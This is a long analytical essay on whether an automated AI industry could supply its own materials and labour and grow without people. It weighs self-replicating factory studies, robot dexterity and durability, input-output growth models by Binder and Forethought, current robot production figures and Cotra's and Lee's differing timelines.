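Supplying the last few per cent of a factory's materials also takes far more soil than supplying the rest. In all three cases the team calculated, a factory could supply more than 90 per cent of its own materials by processing between 2 and 14 tons of soil for each ton of product. To supply everything, a factory using the same 84 elements as US industry would have to process nearly 3,000 tons, while the team's own design, which used only 18 elements, needed 45 tons. Engineers can therefore greatly reduce the soil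 needed for full closure by designing machines that don't use the elements that are hardest to obtain.

### Why a robot cannot copy itself

How impressive it is for a robot to build a copy of itself depends on what it starts with. The NASA team imagined a robot that is complete except for a fuse. A second robot that inserts the fuse has technically made a copy of itself, but it has done almost none of the work.

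A robot contains motors, batteries, sensors, metal and chips, which come from different factories that each depend on others. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, therefore argues that individual robots probably won't copy themselves. A whole set of factories would more plausibly copy itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

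Robots have long helped to make robots. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the Japanese company Fanuc announced in 1980 that industrial robots would make other robots at a new plant with only 100 supervisory staff. The company planned to increase the plant's output from $70 million to $300 million a year within five years while only doubling the staff. But even with no staff, the plant could not have reproduced itself, because it still had to buy steel, electricity and electronics.

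How much a system can make for itself depends as much on what the system includes as on the skill of its robots. A single robot can make almost none of what it uses, a robot factory can make a little, and the world economy has to make all of it. A small system can import what it lacks as it grows towards making everything itself. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) estimates that people could start a lunar industry by landing as little as 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years. People would operate the machines remotely at first, and the industry would gradually make more of its own parts until it needed nothing from Earth.

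An AI industry on Earth has the opposite problem. It already has access to every mine and factory, so it has nowhere else to import parts from, but it depends on human work.

### The arithmetic of the last few per cent

Suppose machines do most of the work, but people still have to do a share, v, of the work that each unit of output requires. Suppose also that people could produce H units if they did all the work themselves. Making Q units with the machines then takes as much human work as making vQ units without them. Since vQ cannot exceed H, output cannot exceed H/v.

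If people still do 5 per cent of the work, output can reach at most 20 times what they could make on their own. If they do 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times, and if they do 0.1 per cent, it is 1,000 times. The limit disappears only when people do none of the work.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks this ceiling is too high to matter much. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. He expects that by then somebody will probably have worked out how to automate that task too.

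Lee says the last 1 per cent of the work is scattered across mines, crawl spaces and telephone poles, which would lower the ceiling because people have to travel to it. If somebody spent nine hours travelling and waiting for every hour of repairs, that 1 per cent would take as much human time as 10 per cent would without the delays, and the ceiling would fall from 100 times to 10 times.

Binder's version also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is doubtful if that task takes years to learn. A shortage of one kind of worker can limit output even while millions of other people are out of work.

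However, Lee's crawl spaces exist because people designed buildings for people. If the AI industry grew 20-fold, about 95 per cent of its buildings would be new, and it could put the cables where robots could reach them. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could accomplish most tasks, perhaps after the world's machines were redesigned with bigger knobs. The NASA team similarly simplified its task by designing a factory that used 18 elements instead of 84. The old mines and power lines would still need attention, but they would make up a shrinking share of the industry.

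Binder and Lee are partly answering different questions. Binder asks how large an automated economy could get, and 20 times larger is a big increase, while Lee asks when it could do without people. An economy at Binder's ceiling would be enormous, but it would use every available worker on the one task machines could not do, and it would stop if those people stopped working.

If the economy grows by repeated doubling, it would also reach the ceiling sooner than it might seem. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings and growing 100-fold takes between six and seven, so raising closure from 95 to 99 per cent allows only about two more doublings. Binder's argument depends on somebody automating the last tasks before the economy reaches the ceiling, and whether they could depends on how hard those tasks are.

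### Advanced chips

The 1982 list of vitamin parts included microelectronics, which have since become much harder to make. The NASA design set aside about three tons for equipment to make electronics. One of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that ASML now sells to chipmakers weighs about 180 tons, more than the whole seed factory.

Binder finds that robots and chips would be only a small fraction of an automated economy's output, so even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly slow its growth. This is a reason not to worry about the amount of chip production, but it doesn't show that machines could make robots and chips on their own. A small input can still be essential, as vitamin C was to sailors who died for lack of a few milligrams a day, and an input's cost is a poor guide to how hard it is to make without people.

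A self-sufficient industry could avoid some of this difficulty. Simple, older chips can control a motor, so most of its machines would not need the latest ones. But the AI models that direct those machines would need either advanced processors or far more of the older ones, with the extra electricity to run them. The industry would have to keep at least a few of the world's most complicated factories running and preserve the tacit knowledge of the people who work in them.

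### Hands and touch

Factories have used robot arms for about 60 years, but most of those arms still end in two parallel fingers or a suction cup. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and sold thousands of factory robots, thinks companies are trying to build better robot hands in the wrong way. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argued that the humanoid robots now being trained will not learn to use their hands as people do.

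AI learned to recognise speech and images and to write text by training on enormous numbers of examples. Brooks argues that this worked because engineers had already spent decades finding ways to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing while keeping what a person needs to understand them. Nobody has done this for touch. The robot companies Figure and Tesla plan to train their robots on videos of people working, but a video does not record how hard somebody is gripping a screwdriver.

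People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. Each human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped a match, fumbled and took four times as long.

But she did light it. She could still feel with the rest of her hand, so the experiment doesn't show what a robot with no sense of touch could do. It does suggest that losing a lot of sensation can slow work without making it impossible. A machine that took four times as long as a person but worked day and night would do about three-quarters as much as a person working eight hours a day.

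Binder replies that a capable mind can make up for a crude hand, so robots lack intelligence, not hardware. People have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have used them to operate on patients. Robots with simple grippers and ordinary cameras can already fold laundry. A robot also doesn't have to hold a drill, because an engineer can bolt the drill to its arm.

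Cotra likewise suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. Collier mentioned another reply, that robots could combine a pressure sensor with infrared or other sensors, much as self-driving cars add laser scanners and radar to cameras that see less well than human eyes. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a blog post on robotics, also rejects Brooks's conclusion but grants that he raises many important points that robot builders should address.

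Brooks and Binder disagree less than they appear to. Brooks mostly disputes the claim that a humanoid robot could take over any human job without changes to the job, while Binder expects companies to change the jobs. Material independence requires only that machines can somehow make and repair every part, even if no robot ever learns to light a match as deftly as a person. But without a good robotic hand, companies would have to redesign a great many jobs, including some they would otherwise automate sooner.

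Brooks also has a stake in the outcome, since his current company sells warehouse robots on wheels, but people selling dexterous hands share some of his worry. In the Chinese-language article *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？* (杨, 2026), Zhang Zhengtao, who chairs a new company that makes such hands, said that nobody yet has a mature way to control a hand with 20 or 30 independent movements at work. He estimated that researchers have openly shared about a million recordings of whole robots handling things, but only tens of thousands of recordings of dexterous hands doing fine work.

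### Wear and repair

The hands also wear out quickly. Zhang said a dexterous hand with touch sensors costs from about 100,000 to several hundred thousand yuan and lasts a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial work. At 100,000 yuan for two months, a single hand would cost several times what a Chinese factory worker earns in that time.

Simpler hands are cheaper but not much more durable. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026) quotes Dong Qinpeng, an engineer at the warehouse-robot company Geek+, who said that hands from leading brands last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so its hands could wear out in about a month. A manager at another robot company said that some hands had broken after lifting five kilograms about 50 times. The manufacturer said that this was not typical and that its hands had survived up to a million grasps under load in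 tests.

Competition among Chinese suppliers is pushing down the price of robot hands. However, Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that developers have yet to show that hands with several fingers can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost.

Durability matters more to a self-reproducing industry than to an ordinary one, because the machines have to produce their own replacements. Suppose building a robot takes 100 days of robot work, including its share of the work in mines and parts factories. A robot that lasts 1,000 days can build ten robots in its lifetime. One that lasts 90 days cannot finish building one, so the number of robots shrinks even though they can make every part they need. The NASA team allowed for this by asking both whether a factory could make its own parts and whether it could make them fast enough.

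A worn-out hand can be repaired without replacing the whole robot, and quick repairs could remove much of the cost. Zhang's company says it can replace, in three minutes and at almost no cost, the cables that work as tendons in its hands. If another robot could replace them, two robots could keep each other running. The industry can also use tougher tools where they are good enough. Dong said two-fingered grippers have almost no problem with wear, but cannot pick up everything in a warehouse that stocks a million different products. Geek+ settled on three fingers as a compromise.

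Lee gives more weight to repair than Binder does. He argues that a robot would be uneconomical if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wore down, whereas a human body can work for decades if fed. An AI population that needed only a thousand robot bodies could tolerate constant breakdowns, he adds, but it would need millions. Lee thinks the human hand might keep an advantage at some tasks because its cells, unlike steel, repair themselves.

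After a lecture by von Neumann in 1948, somebody asked whether computers damaged in an air raid could service themselves. He answered that injured tissue tends to restore itself while industrial materials mostly do not, but he considered this a shortcoming of the technology of his time, not a limit in principle.

### Biological and molecular machines

Some people think AI systems might build with something closer to living tissue instead of making steel robots. Cotra can imagine highly intelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory experiments that eventually produce tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Collier called these "classic nanobots", and Cotra replied that they could come in a range of sizes.

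Cells are an attractive model because they already build copies of themselves, as von Neumann described, and make their own parts as well. A bacterium takes in simple chemicals and copies itself within hours, without a mine or factory. Small things also tend to be quicker to build. Forethought uses animals to estimate an upper limit on how fast self-copying machines might multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, so they can respond to their surroundings in complicated ways.

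These figures show how fast evolved creatures can breed. They are much weaker evidence about machines that engineers might design, which would have to multiply quickly, then stop and build whatever the industry needed. Forethought describes its work as a rough research note and says it has low confidence in it.

The closest thing anyone has made falls well short. In 2021 researchers in the United States reported that small clusters of frog cells, moving around in a dish, could sweep loose cells into piles that grew into new moving clusters. This lasted only a few generations, and the researchers had to supply the loose cells, much as von Neumann had supplied his girders.

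Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, because nobody knows how quickly systems far more intelligent than people could invent new technology. Lee agrees that enough clever AI systems would probably figure something out, but thinks it could take a different kind of technology and decades of work. Neither offers a design, so there is no list of parts to check for gaps as there was for the lunar factory.

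Even a successful design for tiny self-reproducing machines might not be enough to free an AI industry from people. Bacteria reproduce without help, but they make more bacteria, not the silicon chips that today's AI models run on. The tiny machines would also have to build chips and the power supply to run them, or grow another kind of computer that could run the models.

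## How fast could a self-reproducing industry grow?

If machines could make every machine they need, the size of the AI industry would depend on how quickly they could make more of themselves. NASA's engineers assumed that their lunar factory would copy itself in a year. Researchers have since estimated the time from statistics about real factories, and most of their estimates are also about a year. By comparison, world output takes about 23 years to double if it grows by 3 per cent a year. But the researchers assume that machines already do all the work, and the numbers of most kinds of robot are taking much longer than a year to double.

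### Workers that factories can make

A farmer with one tractor gains little from a second if nobody is free to drive it. Binder thinks the same problem explains why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace things that wear out. Extra factories would have no one to staff them. Output per person therefore grows in the long run mainly as people find better ways to produce things, which happens slowly.

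A robot that can do the driver's job removes this limit, because factories can make the driver as well as the tractor. The economy can use its output to build more machines and more robots to run them, which can then build still more. It can keep growing without new inventions, and as long as it reinvests the same share of its output, it grows by the same percentage every year. If robots also get cheaper to build as they multiply, growth speeds up. People call this an industrial explosion.

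One way to estimate the speed is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. If the robot works day and night, it earns back its price in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a price of $100,000, close to what the best humanoid robots cost then, and gets a little under six months.

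But an industry could not double that fast. A robot welder earns a welder's wage only if it has a workshop, steel and electricity, and all of those would have to double too. In Binder's model of the fastest-growing economy, making robots accounts for only 1.4 per cent of output, so a good estimate has to include the other 98.6 per cent.

### The growth formula

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity, ore and machinery goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right within a couple of percentage points. Von Neumann, who designed the self-reproducing machine, also worked out the fastest rate at which an economy described this way could expand.

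The calculation uses two tables. A lists what each industry uses up for every unit it produces, including wear on its machines. K lists the equipment each industry must already have in order to produce one unit a year. If x is the list of what all the industries produce, and they all grow at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + gKx

In words, the economy's output has to replace what production used up (Ax) and supply the new equipment needed for growth (gKx). The fastest possible rate is

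g = 1/ρ((I − A)⁻¹K)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The term (I − A)⁻¹ adds up everything that suppliers, and their suppliers, have to make to deliver one unit of each good. Multiplying it by K gives all the production needed to equip each industry. The largest eigenvalue of the result, ρ, is the number of years the economy would take to build a second set of all its equipment, and the growth rate is 1/ρ.

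A simple example is an economy with only two industries, one that makes machines and one that makes materials. Making one machine a year uses up 0.5 units of materials and requires a stock of 0.8 machines. Making one unit of materials a year wears out 0.1 of a machine and requires a stock of one machine.

To make one machine a year, this economy also has to make 0.5 units of materials, which wears out 0.05 of a machine. That leaves 0.95 machines a year for expansion. It needs 0.8 machines to make machines and 0.5 to make materials, or 1.3 in total, so its growth rate is 0.95/1.3, or about 0.73 a year. New machines help make more as soon as they are finished, so the stock doubles in about 11 months.

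If people took half of the net output for themselves, the growth rate would halve and the doubling time would rise to about 23 months. Feeding and housing people would therefore slow growth but not stop it. Growth would eventually stop if the industry needed a part that only people could make.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder made this calculation for the United States in an essay and in a longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The essay gives 402 industries, and the series uses 398 of them. The tables describe the economy of 2017, the most recent year available. Binder added official figures for how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, along with public roads, water systems and power plants.

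Binder then replaced all the workers in the model with robots and computers. Each robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and does the manual work of about four people. A server with eight AI chips does the thinking of about 130 people and costs $425,000, including its share of a data centre. The figure of 130 is the least certain of these because it relies on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power, whose plausible range covers a factor of 10,000.

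If factories kept today's working hours, this economy could double in 1.2 years. Running them day and night, with normal maintenance stops, would cut the time to under a year. Binder then added several obstacles, and the table shows how the doubling time lengthened.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 11 months |
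| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 12 months |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings take six | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

The last row uses a standard economic model of how people weigh consuming now against having more later. Binder thinks real owners might reinvest more than this model predicts, because a country that saved everything could produce twice as much after two years as a rival that started out equal and saved half.

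In the technical series, making robots and computing ten times more expensive lengthens the doubling time at today's working hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but the cost of AI workers matters more than the essay suggests.

The figures for other rich countries are similar. The average is about 1.3 years, with a range from one year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany. This excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable. Binder could not find reliable data for China but expects its industry could grow somewhat faster, because it uses more labour and less equipment.

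While this economy was growing as fast as it could, construction would rise from about 5 to 20 per cent of output, and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent. Binder measures physical production and doesn't convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse.

The third part of the series considers what would happen if companies redesigned production around robots. They could do without offices and driver's cabs, and they would have little reason to build machines that last 30 years, because such a machine would spend almost all its life as a negligible part of a much larger economy. They could also bring back older methods, such as those of the United States in 1947, which used more workers and less equipment to make many goods. These methods are inefficient when workers are expensive but make sense if they are nearly free. Binder calculates that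 the maximum growth rate of a US economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947.

With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. As Binder acknowledges, this is much less certain than the one-year figure, because it combines several rough estimates. For example, nobody has tested how flimsy an industrial machine can be before the cost of replacing it outweighs the saving.

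### The first few years

No country could grow this fast straight away. The US economy produces a lot of healthcare, housing and retail, but relatively few of the machine tools needed to make more machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to get from that economy to one that makes mostly machinery. It assumes that robots can already do every job and that people's living standards do not fall.

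Machinery production doubles within months because the United States makes little machinery now. Electricity production takes longest to double because the country already produces a great deal, and power plants need a lot of equipment. If new buildings and equipment take about half a year to come into use and owners reinvest half of output, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years.

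In a simpler version, investors start a separate robot economy that receives a fixed share of national output every year. Total output would double in about five years if that share were 13 per cent, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it were 0.1 per cent. The much smaller investment delays the doubling by only about seven years because most of the growth comes from the robot economy itself.

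In Binder's model, a single planner directs every investment, but real investors would compete with one another. Binder expects them to bid up machine prices and construction wages, so goods would become more expensive at first and factories might even hire more people.

### Oil, copper and sunlight

Binder thinks oil is the only raw material that would truly run short during growth on this scale. People have already extracted about half of the 3.1 trillion recoverable barrels. Building a second copy of the world's buildings and equipment would take another 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and there is not enough left to build a fifth copy the same way. Natural gas would last longer, and coal longer still, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

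Metals would be less of a problem. People still use nearly all the copper ever mined, so doubling the world's equipment would mean mining about as much again, from poorer ore. Binder estimates that mining each ton would then take 1.4 times as much equipment as now, and 3.3 times as much once the economy was ten times larger. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder calculates that scarcer metals would reduce annual growth by only about two percentage points, because mining is a small part of the economy.

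An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. Binder's estimates for nuclear power and for solar power with batteries both imply doubling times of about a year and a half at projected 2030 costs. The solar estimate includes only four hours of storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Binder's essay puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

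Energy is the tightest limit because power stations take longest to make up for the resources used to build them. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that today's solar industry needs about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. Binder thinks engineers could make this time far shorter with very thin panels built to last one year instead of 25. Such an energy system might double in weeks, but it would depend on new kinds of solar cell that nobody yet produces on a large scale. Binder also notes that robots and chips have much longer supply chains and might not keep up.

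### Forethought's estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect an industrial explosion to happen in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, as in Lee's society of earpieces. They guess that this could make individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double, because office workers would need new jobs. These changes together would increase physical output about tenfold, after which people could not work any more efficiently.

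In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and in the third, tiny machines that reproduce quickly replace the robots. Davidson and Hadshar mostly estimate the speed of the second stage, using two methods.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they own. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce goods worth about $2.6 trillion, not counting the value of what they bought from others. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would need about two years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think AI managers could make factories two to four times as productive, so they reduce the estimate to a year or less. This method is crude because manufacturers' output includes a lot of food and medicine, which cannot be used to build factories. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers rely on, which Binder's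 method includes.

The other method estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a $100,000 robot that works day and night as well as the best workers. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and earn back its price in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because making so many robots would require building new factories very quickly. Then they shorten it to about a year because AI systems would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They trust this method less than the first.

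The close agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the first method, and both studies use US government figures on capital and output. Both also assume that AI can do every job, so both are wrong if it can't.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest in their main text that the number of robots might initially double in about a year, but at the end of the appendix they say doubling is likely to take a few years. They have low confidence in the whole note.

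Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. For the US economy as a whole, one estimate is that production has to double three times before costs halve. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the cost of a robot halves. Once a robot takes half as much work to build, the same robots can build new ones twice as fast.

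Suppose costs halve every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year. The growth rate then doubles after three years, so the next three doublings take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. If this continued, the industry would become infinitely large within six years, so something has to stop it. Davidson and Hadshar think the final limit is energy. By their estimate, 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as people have built so far. They add that a single kind of equipment that improved more slowly than robots could hold back everything else long before then.

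Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate about an 80 per cent chance that growth would accelerate once robots built and ran chip factories. They reason that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and that any improvement in robot design adds to that. They leave out regulation, war and other ways people might slow growth.

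### Factories take time to build

New factories take months or years to build, and those delays matter more as growth gets faster. In the third part of the series, Binder works through a simple economy in which new equipment becomes useful only after a fixed delay. Without the delay, it would grow at some rate a. With a delay of τ years, it grows at the rate g that satisfies

g = a·e^(−gτ)

Suppose that a is 0.8 a year, so that the economy would double every ten months if new equipment were useful immediately. With a delay of one year, it would double every 17 months. If learning then made all the equipment ten times cheaper, the doubling time would fall to about five months with the delay, compared with one month without it. Cheaper robots can therefore speed up growth much less than Davidson and Hadshar's learning curve suggests, unless builders also get faster.

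Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research group Epoch AI consider six to nine months realistic for building a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. They find that US companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Binder expects robot crews working around the clock to build new factories in three to six months.

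Chip factories take years to build. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that they could become the bottleneck, if not in the first doubling, then perhaps by the fourth, because the industry is so complicated and orders take so long to fill. Binder repeated that chips are a small share of the total and added that companies could start building extra capacity early, but admitted not having studied the question in detail. The reader's worry seems reasonable, because spending more doesn't always shorten a long wait.

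### How many robots factories make now

The number of robots is growing much more slowly than these models allow. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the number of industrial robots at work grew by 9 per cent in 2025, a rate that would double it about every eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029.

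Denain and Rivière look at a wider range of machines and estimate that robot production doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

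Sales of humanoids are growing fastest, but from a very small base, and Denain and Rivière say that most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. The number sold is also uncertain. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports Counterpoint Research's estimate that companies shipped just over 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes the head of an industry body as saying that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the same period.

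Even if demand took off, a shortage of reducers would limit growth. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so robots need these precise gears to trade speed for force. A typical humanoid in Denain and Rivière's analysis uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if none went to other uses. The supply of another type, which manufacturers often use in elbows, would also limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

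The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times what factories made in 2025, and Denain and Rivière expect it to rise. Chinese companies are investing heavily in reducers, which are much easier to make than chips. If demand suddenly surged, reducer production might grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

Denain and Rivière also looked at how production grew when governments suddenly needed far more of a product. US fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Artillery shell production in the United States and Europe was flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and then grew 1.7-fold a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that a similar shock could cut the doubling time for robot arms, drones and wheeled robots to 10 to 16 months.

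In these cases, factories expanded very quickly by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy. Car plants switched to making planes, for example. An entire economy can't expand that way because it has nowhere else to take resources from.

In Denain and Rivière's scenario, demand takes off at the end of 2027 and people still run the factories. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots at work about four years after full automation, and Binder cites these Epoch figures as a sign that this is not unreasonable. That seems fair if production reaches 5 to 10 million a year, but 1.5 to 3 million would not be nearly enough.

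Today's doubling time of three years reflects how many robots people want while robots can do only some jobs, and Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that build robots. That growth rate therefore doesn't refute Binder or Forethought, but nobody has yet seen the process they describe.

### Economists' doubts

Most economists expect much less from AI. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in 2024, estimated that it would add about 1 per cent to US GDP over ten years. Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumed AI would not improve beyond its 2023 abilities.

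The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a more basic problem. In their model of automation, every task is essential, so output depends on the "weak links", the tasks that remain slow. Suppose two tasks each account for half of production and neither can easily replace the other. In one common version of such a model, even an infinite amount of one task would only double total output, because the other would still limit it.

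But Binder's model has weak links too. Its industries use inputs in fixed proportions, so extra steel can't make up for missing electricity. The economy still grows quickly because machines can soon produce more of whichever input is scarce. Weak links therefore limit growth in the way Jones and Tonetti describe only if some essential task remains unautomated.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that growth could become at least ten times faster only if machines fully took over either production or research. Otherwise, the tasks that still need people hold growth back. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output becomes infinite in a finite time once the economy both learns from data and builds up capital. No real economy could do that, so the result is best understood as growth speeding up until it meets a limit that the model leaves out. The paper notes that growth through capital usually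 requires that capital can easily replace labour.

It is harder to say how long the weak links last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an example in which machines take over cognitive work after about 11 years and physical work after about 92. For the roughly 80 years in between, people's physical work limits growth. The title refers to the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that skills people find easy, such as walking and grasping, are often the hardest to automate. The 80-year gap isn't a forecast, because it depends on how much more computing power physical work is assumed to need than cognitive work. But the example shows that a long delay is possible even if AI is better than people at office work.

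Binder accepts that most economists may be right to predict slow growth, but regards their forecast as a prediction that machines will never do all the work. This is a fair description of the disagreement, since the economic models mostly give similar results for what would happen after full automation but cannot show whether engineers will achieve it.

### From 1 per cent to half of the economy

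Even an industry that doubled every year would take years to become a large part of the economy, because it would start small. Suppose a self-reproducing industry starts at 1 per cent of world output, a little over a trillion dollars a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. If it doubled every year, it would be as large as the rest of the economy in about seven years. If it doubled every three years, the current average for robot production, it would need about 23 years.

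| Starting share of world output | Doubles every year | Doubles every two years | Doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 7 years | 14 years | 23 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 years | 22 years | 34 years |

The industry's growth rate matters far more than its starting size. If it doubled every year, starting ten times smaller would delay it by only about three and a half years. An industry that started at 1 per cent of the size of the human economy and grew by 9 per cent a year, as the number of industrial robots did in 2025, would need about 80 years to catch up.

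These figures assume that the industry keeps up its pace throughout, but Binder's work on the first few years suggests it would not. Electricity supply in particular would take years to double the first time, and the industry would probably still be competing with everyone else for it.

Most of the change would also come late. An industry that started at 1 per cent of world output and doubled every year would make up only about 7 per cent after three years, but half after seven.

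## When might the industry be able to run without people?

The growth models start from the point when machines can do every job, and none of them predicts when that will be. Cotra's and Lee's predictions are decades apart.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that "there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years" and that it was "more likely than not within ten". She meant that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and keep growing for centuries.

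In his conversation with Cotra, Lee gave a "less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years". His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen. He found it hard to choose numbers, but 20 years was the earliest that sounded plausible to him.

Lee and Cotra disagree more about robots than about AI. Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities it needed within ten years, but he doubted that it would have enough robots to operate. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software work in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent.

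She allows only a couple of years between AI becoming able to do the work and the industry using it everywhere. By then, she argues, earlier AI systems will already do much of the industry's work, so newer ones can quickly replace them. AI companies could also take over suppliers that are slow to automate.

### Minds or bodies

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If so, the industry could run without people sooner, because a company can copy better software to every robot it has already built, whereas it has to manufacture better bodies one at a time.

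Some recent evidence supports her. OpenAI's language model Astra taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm, although OpenAI did not design it to control machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The article adds that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. But it is much harder to build a robot that can repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years.

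Robots have advanced, but their work is still narrow. In an 11-month trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid called Figure 02 loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. That is about five hours per working day, at one part every 50 seconds. The robot did only this task, and humanoids tend to slow down or stop when a part or its position changes.

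Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, made a fuller case for doubt in September in *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). A robot recently ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt, but picking up a drinks can is still very difficult for robots. They can't learn new jobs as flexibly as people, and the best demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes. Solving these problems, and those of breakdowns and cost, could take many years or even decades.

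About half of that list concerns software, which is closer to Cotra's diagnosis than to Lee's. If AI research speeds up, robots could soon get much better at learning new jobs and keeping track of long ones. Faster software progress would help less with breakdowns. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, a factory that is 99 per cent reliable loses about five hours a month, and stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Even at $10,000 a minute, those five hours would cost $3 million.

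### From a prototype to a hundred million robots

Lee thinks that once the first robot has all the relevant human abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Cotra asked whether people should simply extrapolate once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but said reliability is much harder to forecast. Ten years ago, the software in Waymo's driverless cars handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

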